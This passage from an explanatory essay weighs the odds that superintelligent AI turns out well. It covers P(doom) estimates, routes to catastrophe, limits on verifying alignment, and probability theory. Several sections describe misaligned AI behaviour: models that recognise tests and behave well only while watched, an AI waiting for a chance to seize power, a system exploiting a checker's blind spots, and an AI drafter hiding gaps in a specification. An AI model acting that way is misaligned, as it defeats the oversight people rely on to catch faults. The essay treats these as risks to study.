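# How to reason about the odds that superintelligent AI turns out well

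## What is being estimated

Superintelligence usually means an AI that substantially surpasses the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Several companies are trying to build one. People who study the prospect disagree about whether it would turn out well for humanity, and since nobody can prove it either way, they debate how likely a good outcome is.

That argument reached the general public in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, backed him the same night, writing "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (reproduced in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for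 superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. An AI is aligned if it pursues what its makers or users intend, including in situations nobody tested.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's reply for either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. Most of this quarrel was about motives. People paid less attention to which outcome the 10% referred to, which is less obvious than it looks.

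### Credence and conditional probability

Hubinger's figure is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The percentages people meet most often, by contrast, are measured frequencies. If a train ran late on 30 of the last 300 mornings, it was late 10% of the time. A passenger on that train who wonders whether she locked her front door has no such record to consult, but she may still be 90% sure that she did, and sure enough to go on to work. Every figure for the odds that AI destroys humanity is a credence, because the event has never happened and so no frequency can be measured.

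A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true, written P(A|B) and read "the probability of A given B". Say the same passenger has a connection to catch, and misses it 60% of the time when her train runs late. Then P(missed|late) is 60%. Since the train runs late one morning in ten, she misses the connection through lateness on only 6% of mornings. The 60% applies only to mornings when the train is late and the 6% applies to all mornings, so two people who quote these figures may seem to disagree only because one of them left out the condition.

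### The history of P(doom)

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "P(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning whose members took an early interest in the dangers of AI. For more than a decade, mostly LessWrong members and AI researchers used the term. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two prominent AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn about where the technology was heading.

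Public estimates of P(doom) range from under 0.01%, from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to over 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with the averages from surveys of researchers in between. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, and some arises because people are answering different questions. Isaac King complained of this in a January 2024 LessWrong post that urged people to stop talking about P(doom). A less drastic remedy is to check which event each figure refers to, under what condition, and by when, before comparing it with another.

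### Event, condition and deadline

The event being estimated can be defined narrowly or very broadly. Axios calls "doom" a catch-all that covers people using AI to make biological weapons as well as systems slipping out of human control. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) avoids this ambiguity by saying at the outset that he means only extinction by AI. This standard is so strict that a plague that killed 99.9% of humanity would not count, because about eight million people would survive.

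The choice of which outcome to estimate can more than double one person's answer. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. He put the chance of a broader outcome, in which humanity somehow irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI, at about 50%. Headlines tended to use the 50% figure.

The condition is the part of an estimate that speakers most often leave unsaid. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, assuming that someone creates superintelligence. Suppose a person agrees with Irving but sees only a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives, and does any damage it will do, in the next ten years. That person should put the overall risk from superintelligence over the decade at 0.5 × 0.2,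 or 10%. This figure matches Hubinger's lower bound and is far below Irving's, even though the person agrees with Irving.

A condition can also concern what people do beforehand. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that if "we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. This is close to a flat prediction given the condition, but it leaves open how likely he thinks it is that better alignment methods will arrive in time. Journalists sometimes add a condition. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports Hubinger's 10% as applying "without proper safeguards", a phrase missing from the post that Axios quotes. The phrase turns the figure into a warning about carelessness, when the original was a forecast that already allowed for whatever precautions Hubinger expects the companies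 to take.

The estimates also cover different periods. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, roughly four years off, and Hubinger of the next ten years. If the risk were the same every year, a total of 10% over ten years would mean about 1.05% a year, because 0.9895 to the tenth power is about 0.9. The same yearly risk comes to only about 4% over four years. Gowers mentions a 30% chance of extinction within five years as a belief that is not extreme in some circles. That total is three times as high as 10% over ten years, but the yearly risk, at nearly 7%, is between six and seven times as high.

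Nobody expects the risk to be constant, though. If most of it comes with superintelligence, the yearly risk stays low until such a system exists and then jumps. Two people who agree about how dangerous the technology is can still give very different numbers for 2030 if they disagree about when it will arrive. Converting an estimate for one deadline into an estimate for another therefore requires a view on when superintelligence will arrive. Some people avoid this by counting from the invention, as Christiano did with his estimate for the ten years after powerful AI is built.

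The estimate can also depend on when the event counts as having occurred. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves "extinction" for the point at which every living member of the species has disappeared, so a population that could no longer have children would not yet be extinct. Under this definition, a ten-year question would resolve as "no" if a disaster made extinction inevitable in year nine but the last person died in year sixty.

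### Three figures that sound alike

Hubinger's statement meets these tests fairly well. The event is the death of all humans through AI, and the deadline is around September 2036. He states no condition, so his figure is probably an overall probability, which already includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence by then. If he thought that chance was one half, and that nearly all the danger came from superintelligence, his figure would imply a risk of more than 20% if superintelligence is built by the deadline.

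Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a larger number a year earlier. Asked on stage for his P(doom), he said he hated the term but put the chance "that things go really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He gave no deadline or condition, and he left the event vague. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interprets it as including existential risks, threats to the systems society runs on, and serious misuse of AI. His answer is therefore consistent with a 3% chance of extinction and a 22% chance of other disasters. He gave the remaining 75% to things going "really, really well", which leaves no room for a middling future, so the answer probably isn't a careful division of the possibilities.

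Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports. But the event attached to his numbers has moved about. In 2025, according to TechSpot, he gave 10 to 20% for AI eventually taking control away from humans. By October 2026 he was giving 10 to 20% for extinction over the coming decades, in a Guardian interview that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). An AI could take control and leave people alive, so loss of control ought to be the likelier of the two. Either Hinton became more worried in between, or he thinks that a takeover would nearly always end in extinction, or the range is too rough to register the difference. His own remarks favour the last reading. He told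 the Guardian that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. (He was answering Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had called the number unscientific.)

Hinton's timeline has also shortened. *“AI教父”辛顿* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he told the BBC he used to think 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now thinks perhaps ten or fewer. A 10% risk spread evenly over forty years is about 0.26% a year, and over ten years it is about four times that. So a person can give the same 10% estimate for years while becoming much more alarmed.

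Hinton's estimate also depends on whether he includes other people's views. In a 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, he said that his own impression was above 50%, but that he arrived at 10 to 20% after allowing for the views of others. Both are honest credences, but a reader who treats the lower figure as one independent opinion among many counts some of the other opinions twice.

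We can't use these estimates to rank the three men by how worried they are. Amodei's 25% is consistent with a chance of extinction either lower or higher than Hubinger's, and we can't tell which from what he said on stage.

### Why survival is not enough

All three figures describe something bad. Estimating the odds that superintelligence turns out well also requires defining "well", and the absence of extinction is too weak a definition. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three extreme endpoints. In the first, every human is dead. In the second, civilisation has collapsed and permanently lost the capacity to recover, although people may survive. In the third, which they call permanent human disempowerment, humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. They note that this could happen while people survive and even prosper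 materially.

The disempowered future is the hardest to picture because it can come about without any single disaster. Governments, firms and courts might hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide better and faster. Eventually, there may be nobody left who understands the decisions well enough to overrule them, or who controls anything the systems depend on. Handing over decisions is not by itself a catastrophe, because people who can still replace the systems, or revise the arrangement through working institutions, have kept control in the sense that matters. The loss becomes existential only when people have permanently lost both options.

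A good outcome here means that superintelligence exists and no existential catastrophe follows. Permanent disempowerment and irrecoverable collapse count as catastrophes alongside extinction. Some people might call permanent disempowerment good if life under it were comfortable, and this view has some force if the AI reliably wants what people want and people chose the arrangement knowing what they were giving up. It still counts as a catastrophe here because an irreversible handover leaves no remedy if the AI's values turn out to be slightly wrong, or if later generations want something else. Even with these exclusions the definition is lenient, since a world with mass unemployment and several brutal but recoverable wars would count as a good outcome.

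### Sudden and gradual routes

The three endpoints overlap, because survivors of a collapse might also live under AI systems that they can't influence. Adding up the endpoints' probabilities would count such futures twice. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this by also separating the routes. On the sudden route, an AI-related failure spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows. That catastrophe becomes existential only if preservation and recovery also fail. On the gradual route, authority passes to AI systems, human agency erodes, and the means of restoring it disappear, all without such a catastrophe.

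Since a given future either contains a civilisation-scale catastrophe or does not, the two routes add up without double counting. Let C be such a catastrophe and E an existential outcome within some fixed period. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E|C) + P(not C) × P(E|not C).

The paper doesn't estimate a probability of extinction, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that in the fifty years after someone builds superintelligence, the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe is 20%, and that humanity fails to recover from 30% of such catastrophes. The sudden route then contributes 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If the chance of sliding into permanent disempowerment over the same period is 10% in the other 80% of futures, that contributes 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. The total chance of either outcome is 14%.

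If half of the unrecovered catastrophes kill everyone, and the gradual route kills nobody, the probability of extinction is 3%. So someone with these beliefs can truthfully answer 3%, 14% or 20%, depending on whether they are asked about extinction, existential catastrophe or a civilisation-scale disaster.

Splitting the routes also shows what different precautions would buy. Better shelters, seed stores and backup infrastructure might cut the share of catastrophes that are beyond recovery from 30% to 10%. That takes the sudden route from 6% to 2% and the total to 10%, and does nothing about the gradual route. Halving the chance of a catastrophe in the first place looks at least as good, but it brings the total down only to 12%. The sudden route falls to 3%, while the gradual one rises from 8% to 9%, because the futures spared a disaster are still exposed to slow disempowerment. (This assumes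 that they run the same 10% risk as the others. A society that had just prevented a catastrophe might be more careful about what it delegates, or more complacent.)

Those totals are all conditional on superintelligence existing. If the chance that anyone builds it is 60%, the overall probability of an existential catastrophe from it is 0.6 × 0.14, or 8.4%, and the probability of a good outcome is 0.6 × 0.86, or 51.6%. In the remaining 40% of futures, nobody builds superintelligence, so neither outcome occurs, though weaker AI could still do great harm. An overall P(doom) of 8% therefore does not mean a 92% chance that superintelligence turns out well.

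## Why alignment cannot be guaranteed in advance

Nobody would need to estimate these odds if the builders of a superintelligence could prove, before switching it on, that it would do what they intended. Engineers already prove properties of some smaller programs, including software that schedules trains, but a superintelligence presents four obstacles. No procedure can sort every possible program into harmful and harmless. On real computers, whose memory is finite, such a procedure exists but may take longer than anyone can wait. A proof also needs an exact statement to prove, and nobody has one for "does no harm". Testing, the usual substitute for proof, can't distinguish an aligned system from one that recognises tests and behaves well during them.

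### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can always work out, in finite time, whether any given program will finish or run forever on a given input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict. The program would loop forever if the verdict was "finishes" and stop if the verdict was "runs forever". The verdict would be wrong either way, so the procedure can't exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the procedure to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up the entry for his own book and then does the opposite.

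Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turned this into a result about harm:

1. Assume that a perfect harm-checker exists. Given any program and any input, it works out in finite time whether running the program would harm people.
2. Pick any program T and input I, and ask whether T finishes when it runs on I.
3. Write an agent that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world so that this step can't hurt anyone, and then does something that harms people.
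4. The agent gets to the harmful step only if T finishes. It therefore harms people if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Give the agent to the harm-checker. A verdict of "harmful" means that T finishes, and "harmless" means that it never does.

The harm-checker would then solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing showed is impossible, so no perfect harm-checker can exist.

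The argument isn't specific to harm, and Henry Rice had proved the general case in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property, provided that the property concerns what the program does and that some programs have it while others lack it. Alignment meets both conditions, because it concerns behaviour, and because a program that stops at once without doing anything never disobeys its makers, while other programs plainly do. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as the number of lines.

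The troublesome programs can be short and easy to read. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a forbidden safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> or proved the conjecture. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so certifying it would require proving the conjecture. Watching the program run could reveal a violation but could never prove that it is safe.

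A superintelligence might also rewrite its own code, so a safety certificate for today's version might not hold for tomorrow's. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that for a broad class of rewriting rules, no procedure can decide for every system whether its next rewrite will preserve a given safety property. The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time, to the property of staying safe through the rewrite. He argues that having a second AI supervise the first doesn't solve the problem, because any supervisor capable of auditing a fully general system is also fully general and would itself need to be certified.

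### Systems built to be checked

All of these results concern a checker that must be right about every program. A developer needs only a proof about the one program she intends to run, and she can choose that program.

Undecidability in this sense applies only to infinite families of questions. For a single program, either the procedure that always prints "harmful" or the one that always prints "harmless" must be correct. It can be hard to know which, though for some programs it is easy.

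Melo and colleagues base their reply on this. They propose starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. Their simplest example is an image classifier whose output should be a probability. Training alone might not keep the output between 0 and 1, but adding a final step that maps any number into that range does, whatever the network has learned.

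Melo and colleagues suggest doing the same for alignment. A judge function checks each output before release and replaces anything it rejects with a harmless default, so the whole system meets the judge's standard by construction. This only works if the network always finishes its computation. An agent that calls the network in a loop may never finish, so the designer has to add a counter that stops the loop. Melo and colleagues also concede that somebody still has to write the judge, which is the main difficulty in practice.

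A checker can also avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem if it is allowed to reject programs it cannot prove safe. The eBPF verifier, which checks extension programs before they run in the core of the Linux operating system, works this way and therefore rejects some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle tested a crude version of this policy on every possible toy machine with a few internal states. Rejecting any machine that contained the forbidden operation never let a bad one through, but the share of harmless machines accepted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the number of states rose from three to five.

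Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricting the class of programs doesn't help here because, they argue, a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the whole world as its input, and existing verification methods can't handle either. They describe the methods fairly, but a program can be general and still have behaviour we can prove. Consider a program that runs any other program in isolation and prints "done" if that program ever finishes. It is as general as a computer can be, and it obviously harms nobody. We can't predict when it will print "done", but we know it will never print anything else. This example also counts against *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which argues from Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably.

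Alfonseca and colleagues are right that a useful superintelligence would act on the results of its computations. The more it does with them, the harder it is to find a design whose safety follows from its structure.

Gumbau Mezquita objects to Melo and colleagues on different grounds. Restricting AI to finite machines that always halt makes it possible to check any one machine, but no procedure can certify a property across all finite machines, and a self-modifying system might turn into any of them. A designer could let the system adopt a new version only if it comes with a proof that the new version keeps the property. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, so a system has trouble proving that a successor that reasons by the same rules is sound. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists this theorem among dozens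 of such limits.

Mathematics doesn't rule out a provably aligned AI. But today's models are trained networks whose behaviour nobody designed piece by piece, and nobody has yet built a highly capable system from parts with proven properties.

### Checks that take too long

Turing's argument assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with m bits of memory can be in at most 2<sup>m</sup> states. If it runs for 2<sup>m</sup> steps without doing anything forbidden, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it will only repeat itself. In principle, a checker could watch any program on the machine for that long and correctly determine whether it would ever do anything forbidden.

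With 300 bits of memory, 2<sup>m</sup> is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With a million bits, which is tiny by modern standards, it has about 300,000 digits.

Pérez-Acle uses a variant of Turing's trick to prove that checking a program by reading its code can't always be much faster than running it. The proof uses a program that has a limit of T steps, runs the checker on its own code, and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the checker finishes with time to spare, its verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore spend roughly T steps on this program, even though the program is short. A similar argument shows that a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs roughly m bits or more itself, so a small, trusted program can't reliably check every huge one.

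*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. For an idealised version of the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, the corresponding problem can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

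These are all worst-case results, and most cases may be much easier. Gumbau Mezquita illustrates intractability with chess, which has a finite number of positions, around 10<sup>44</sup>, but too many for any computer to search. Chess also shows that the worst case can matter little, because in a great many positions a computer can prove a forced win in under a second.

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, each 4 to 24 instructions long, to compare typical cases with worst cases. Only 1.6% of them performed the forbidden operation. A test that ran each program for eight steps wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs. Running them for 32 steps cut this to 0.2%, and 128 steps caught them all. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

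The reply that worst cases are rare is more reassuring if a superintelligence would resemble a random program than if it would resemble an adversarial one. Unlike a random program, a misaligned superintelligence might try to pass inspection, and it could be much better at finding the checker's blind spots than the people who built the checker. Developers can also produce adversarial programs without any intent on the AI's part. If they keep adjusting a system until it passes a check, they select for systems that pass, including any whose faults the check misses. The reply is therefore strongest for systems that are already aligned or too weak to exploit a checker.

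### What a proof would be about

Even if proofs took no effort, someone would have to decide what to prove. A proof or test checks a system against a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. "Never opens the safe" is easy to specify because opening the safe is a definite event. Harm is much harder to specify. If an AI gives medical advice that is right for most patients, and one patient dies after following it, the specification has to settle whether the AI caused the death and whether that counts as a violation.

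Großmann argues that no fixed specification could capture human values, because people disagree, change their minds, and may want different things as a result of using AI widely. Preventing extinction doesn't require agreement about everything people value, which makes it easier to decide what to forbid. But the specification still has to cover all the ways an AI's actions could lead to extinction.

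Whether an action is dangerous can also depend on facts that nobody knows. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on closely related binding, so the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. Inspecting the AI more closely would not have revealed this danger, because the relevant fact was about the pathogen. A proof of safety therefore needs a model of the world as well as a specification.

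*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious attempt to supply all the pieces. Its 17 authors include Bengio and Stuart Russell, another of the field's best-known scientists. The paper proposes an approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, with three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate others can audit. If an AI proposed a new way to run a power grid, for instance, the verifier would use the world model to work out what could happen and check that none of it broke the specification.

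The certificate can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing power. The paper draws a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. The paper argues that testing alone can't offer similar confidence in AI. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

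Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications, and designing the world model to include too many possible effects rather than too few. Großmann objects that the guarantee still depends on the specification and the model, and that an accurate model is a strong assumption in an open and changing world.

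Suppose a certificate limits the chance of serious harm to one in a million, provided that the model and the specification leave out nothing important. The engineers are 95% confident that nothing important is missing, and they think the chance of serious harm is 10% if something is. The total risk is then about 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, and the one-in-a-million risk adds almost nothing to it. A proof a thousand times stronger would leave the total at about 0.5%, while halving the 5% doubt would halve it. The result is still a credence, but it is much better than the 10% the engineers would have faced if the certificate had been uninformative.

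Narrower specifications are easier to trust. Developers can state exactly which machines an AI may contact, or require it to publish a signed record before each action. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements of the latter kind, because a finite record can prove that the system has complied. Requirements that a system never do something, or that it always eventually do something, are harder to prove, because the system might break the first at its next step and might never fulfil the second. But a system can do great damage while obeying narrow rules. If it may write to people, it can try to persuade them to do what its restrictions forbid it to do.

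The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the proposal through a programme called Safeguarded AI, whose first director was Dalrymple. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its mathematical tools and would expand the tools themselves, because general AI had improved faster than the agency expected. Dalrymple has since become an adviser, Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists cybersecurity as the main application. Cybersecurity is an easier target than superintelligence because programmers can state exactly requirements such as "no outsider can read this part of the memory".

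### When proofs become cheap

The agency's new plan relies on AI to do the proving. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes a toolkit that fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified software and other products at great speed. Recent mathematics makes this look realistic. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

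A sceptic can be confident in the result without reading the 17 million lines. They only need to trust the program that checks those lines and read the statement of the theorem, which is a few lines long and which mathematicians have understood since 1859. The result also settles whether some odd programs are safe. The Riemann hypothesis has an equivalent form that a single whole number could refute, so one can write a program that searches for such a number and opens the safe if it finds one. Since November, anyone can certify that this program is safe, which nobody could do before.

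Proofs that take little work to produce could let developers verify the software that confines an AI, the monitors that watch it, and the systems it would have to break into to cause trouble. Much of this verification previously took too much work to attempt. It would reduce the risk that a system escapes through ordinary software bugs, and it would make the second obstacle less serious wherever the hard cases are rare.

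Alignment, though, still has no equivalent of those few lines. An AI could draft a specification, perhaps better than any person could, but Lean can only compare one formal statement with another. People have to judge whether a formal statement captures what they mean by harm, and a specification detailed enough to cover everything a superintelligence might do could be far too long for them to read. They would also need a reason to trust the AI that drafted it, since a misaligned one could leave a gap that served its own aims. So even if proofs become almost effortless to produce, the specification can remain as hard to check as before.

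### Models that recognise a test

Developers can't prove that a model is aligned, so they test it. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently because of it, limits what they can learn from testing. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a theorem about this limit.

The argument assumes that an evaluator sees a model's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions, and that models can respond to signals correlated with being tested, such as the style of the prompts. It also assumes that there are two possible models that behave identically in every interaction the tests cover, whatever the signal, but differently in some interaction outside them. One could be aligned and the other not, so no test limited to those interactions can determine which of the two the evaluator has.

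The probability of any transcript depends on what the evaluator does, the signals present during the test, and how the model responds to both. The first two are the same for either model, and by assumption so is the third. Every transcript is therefore equally likely to come from either model, as is every score computed from the transcripts, so no analysis of the results can tell the models apart better than random guessing.

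The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which is close to the conclusion itself. But that assumption is hard to deny, because large models can represent an enormous variety of behaviour and a finite set of tests constrains only some of it.

The same reasoning would apply to a model that couldn't tell it was being tested, or to a bridge, since inspectors can't try every load in every wind. But a model that recognises tests could behave well only while it is being tested, whereas a bridge's strength doesn't depend on whether inspectors are present. Running thousands more tests of the same kind then adds little, because the model can recognise those too.

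Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far a model's behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in use. The limit depends on how much the model's surroundings reveal about whether it is being tested, and it is zero if they reveal nothing. If a simple yes-or-no cue is right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, the probability of any kind of response can differ between tests and use by at most about ten percentage points. If the cue is right 95% of the time, the limit is too loose to be useful. Making tests realistic therefore helps, but some situations may be very hard to fake. An AI that behaves well until it has a real chance to seize power could treat that chance itself as the cue.

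The theorem doesn't rule out other kinds of evidence. Researchers might find a difference by examining the model's internals, or they might know enough about training to judge that it rarely produces the misaligned twin. Santos-Grueiro stresses that his result is conditional and doesn't make behavioural tests worthless. A failed test can expose a fault, and passing many varied tests eliminates every model that would have failed them, so test results can still shift the odds.

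### From "no guarantee" to a probability

None of the four obstacles yields a probability that superintelligence will be aligned. Imagine one world in which 99% of the superintelligences that people might realistically build are aligned, and another in which 1% are. Rice's theorem is true in both, so it is no evidence about which one we live in. Most of the papers presenting these results make the same point. Pérez-Acle declines to give a probability of harm, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that self-modifying systems could be safe even though no procedure can certify that they will stay safe.

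Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a chain of events that ends in a nuclear launch, yet people open apps all day without worrying. They doubt that similar confidence would be justified for superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it has to be based on what superintelligence would be like. Computability theory only rules out an error rate of zero for a general harm-checker, and they accept that the rate could be arbitrarily small.

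The obstacles can still change someone's estimate indirectly, by removing a safeguard they were counting on. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that developers will prove their system aligned before launching it and, for reasons unrelated to these obstacles, a 20% risk of catastrophe if they don't. Assuming a proof would eliminate the risk, the total is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%. If that person becomes convinced that no such proof is coming, the estimate rises to 20%.

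It may well be impossible to check in advance how a system would behave in every situation, but it doesn't follow that the system will behave badly in the situations that arise. Nobody has checked how an airline pilot would act in every possible emergency, yet most flights land safely. People often overlook this. An opinion piece in Scientific American, for example, calls alignment "a fool's errand" and accuses safety researchers of attempting something that the scale of the problem makes impossible.

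Großmann uses "not solvable" to mean that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, and he says that worst-case results don't rule out success in restricted ones. This claim is narrower than his title suggests. It is well supported, and alignment could still be very likely if it is true.

He also argues that even a tiny failure rate can produce many failures if a system acts often enough, so near-perfect alignment may not be good enough. This argument does bear on the odds, but how worrying it is depends on numbers he doesn't supply. If a system performs a billion actions, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. If the chance per action is one in a trillion, the probability is about 0.1%. Most failures would not be catastrophic, so a chatbot's failure rate can't be used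 directly as the chance of catastrophe per action.

Großmann argues that alignment is "not sufficient" because individually aligned systems can still do harm together or through their effects on institutions. He cites an experiment in which organisations of AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He grants that none of the studies he cites showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The argument still matters for a good outcome as defined earlier, because people could permanently hand over control to systems that did what they were asked at every step.

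Both halves of his title fit into one formula:

P(good) = P(aligned) × P(good|aligned) + P(misaligned) × P(good|misaligned).

"Not solvable" means we can't be certain of P(aligned) in advance, and "not sufficient" means P(good|aligned) is below 1. If both probabilities are 95%, and misalignment always ends badly, the chance of a good outcome is about 90%. If both are 10%, it is 1%. Großmann's arguments are consistent with either result.

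Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to stop developing AI until someone has solved alignment. If "solved" means a guarantee that covers every situation, the pause might never end. If it means that the risk has fallen below some acceptable level, somebody has to estimate the risk, and impossibility theorems don't help with that.

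## What a probability means when there is no track record

Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so any estimate of the risk from one has to be made without past cases. Some people conclude that such an estimate is meaningless, and a respectable theory of probability, that of the mathematician Richard von Mises, supports them. He held that probabilities belong only to long series of repeated events. An insurer can work out what share of forty-year-old men die within a year, but von Mises wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one particular man, "has no meaning at all for us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*). Few people could live by this rule, because it would also forbid giving odds on the next election, which will happen only once.

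### Credences as prices

The usual alternative is to treat a probability as a credence, or degree of belief, and measure it by a price. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if people land on Mars before 2050 and nothing otherwise. If Maria would buy the ticket for anything below $45 and sell it for anything above, her credence in a landing is 45%. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this idea in the early twentieth century. The method works for single events because the price depends only on what one person thinks.

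Treating credences as prices also gives a reason to keep them consistent with one another. Suppose Maria gives a 20% chance to a first landing in the 2030s, 25% to one in the 2040s, and 55% to one in either decade. A bookmaker sells her the either-decade ticket for $55 and buys the two single-decade tickets from her for $20 and $25. She loses $10 whatever happens, because whenever her ticket pays $100, she owes $100 on one of the two she sold. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A bookmaker can make one against exactly those people whose credences break the rules of probability. Credences that obey the rules are called coherent.

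Coherence rules out very little. Someone who is 99.9% sure that a particular sentence rules the universe is coherent, as long as she gives 0.1% to the alternative. Calibration is a more demanding test, because it compares stated probabilities with how often the predicted events happen. A forecaster who has answered "20%" to five hundred unrelated questions about elections, trials and rocket launches is well calibrated at 20% if about a hundred of the events happened, even though each question came up only once.

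In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander argues that a probability only has to be useful for making decisions. He imagines top forecasters giving a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. An oil trader who relied on their numbers would do better in the long run than one who relied on random numbers, so Alexander sees no reason to deny that 17% is the chance of impeachment.

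A forecaster can be well calibrated and still useless. If she gives each of ten events a 50% chance and five happen, her calibration is perfect, but her clients have learned nothing. Another forecaster, who gives those five events a 90% chance and the rest 10%, is less well calibrated, since all of her 90% events happened, but she is far more helpful. The Brier score is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.01.

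### Bets that nobody can collect

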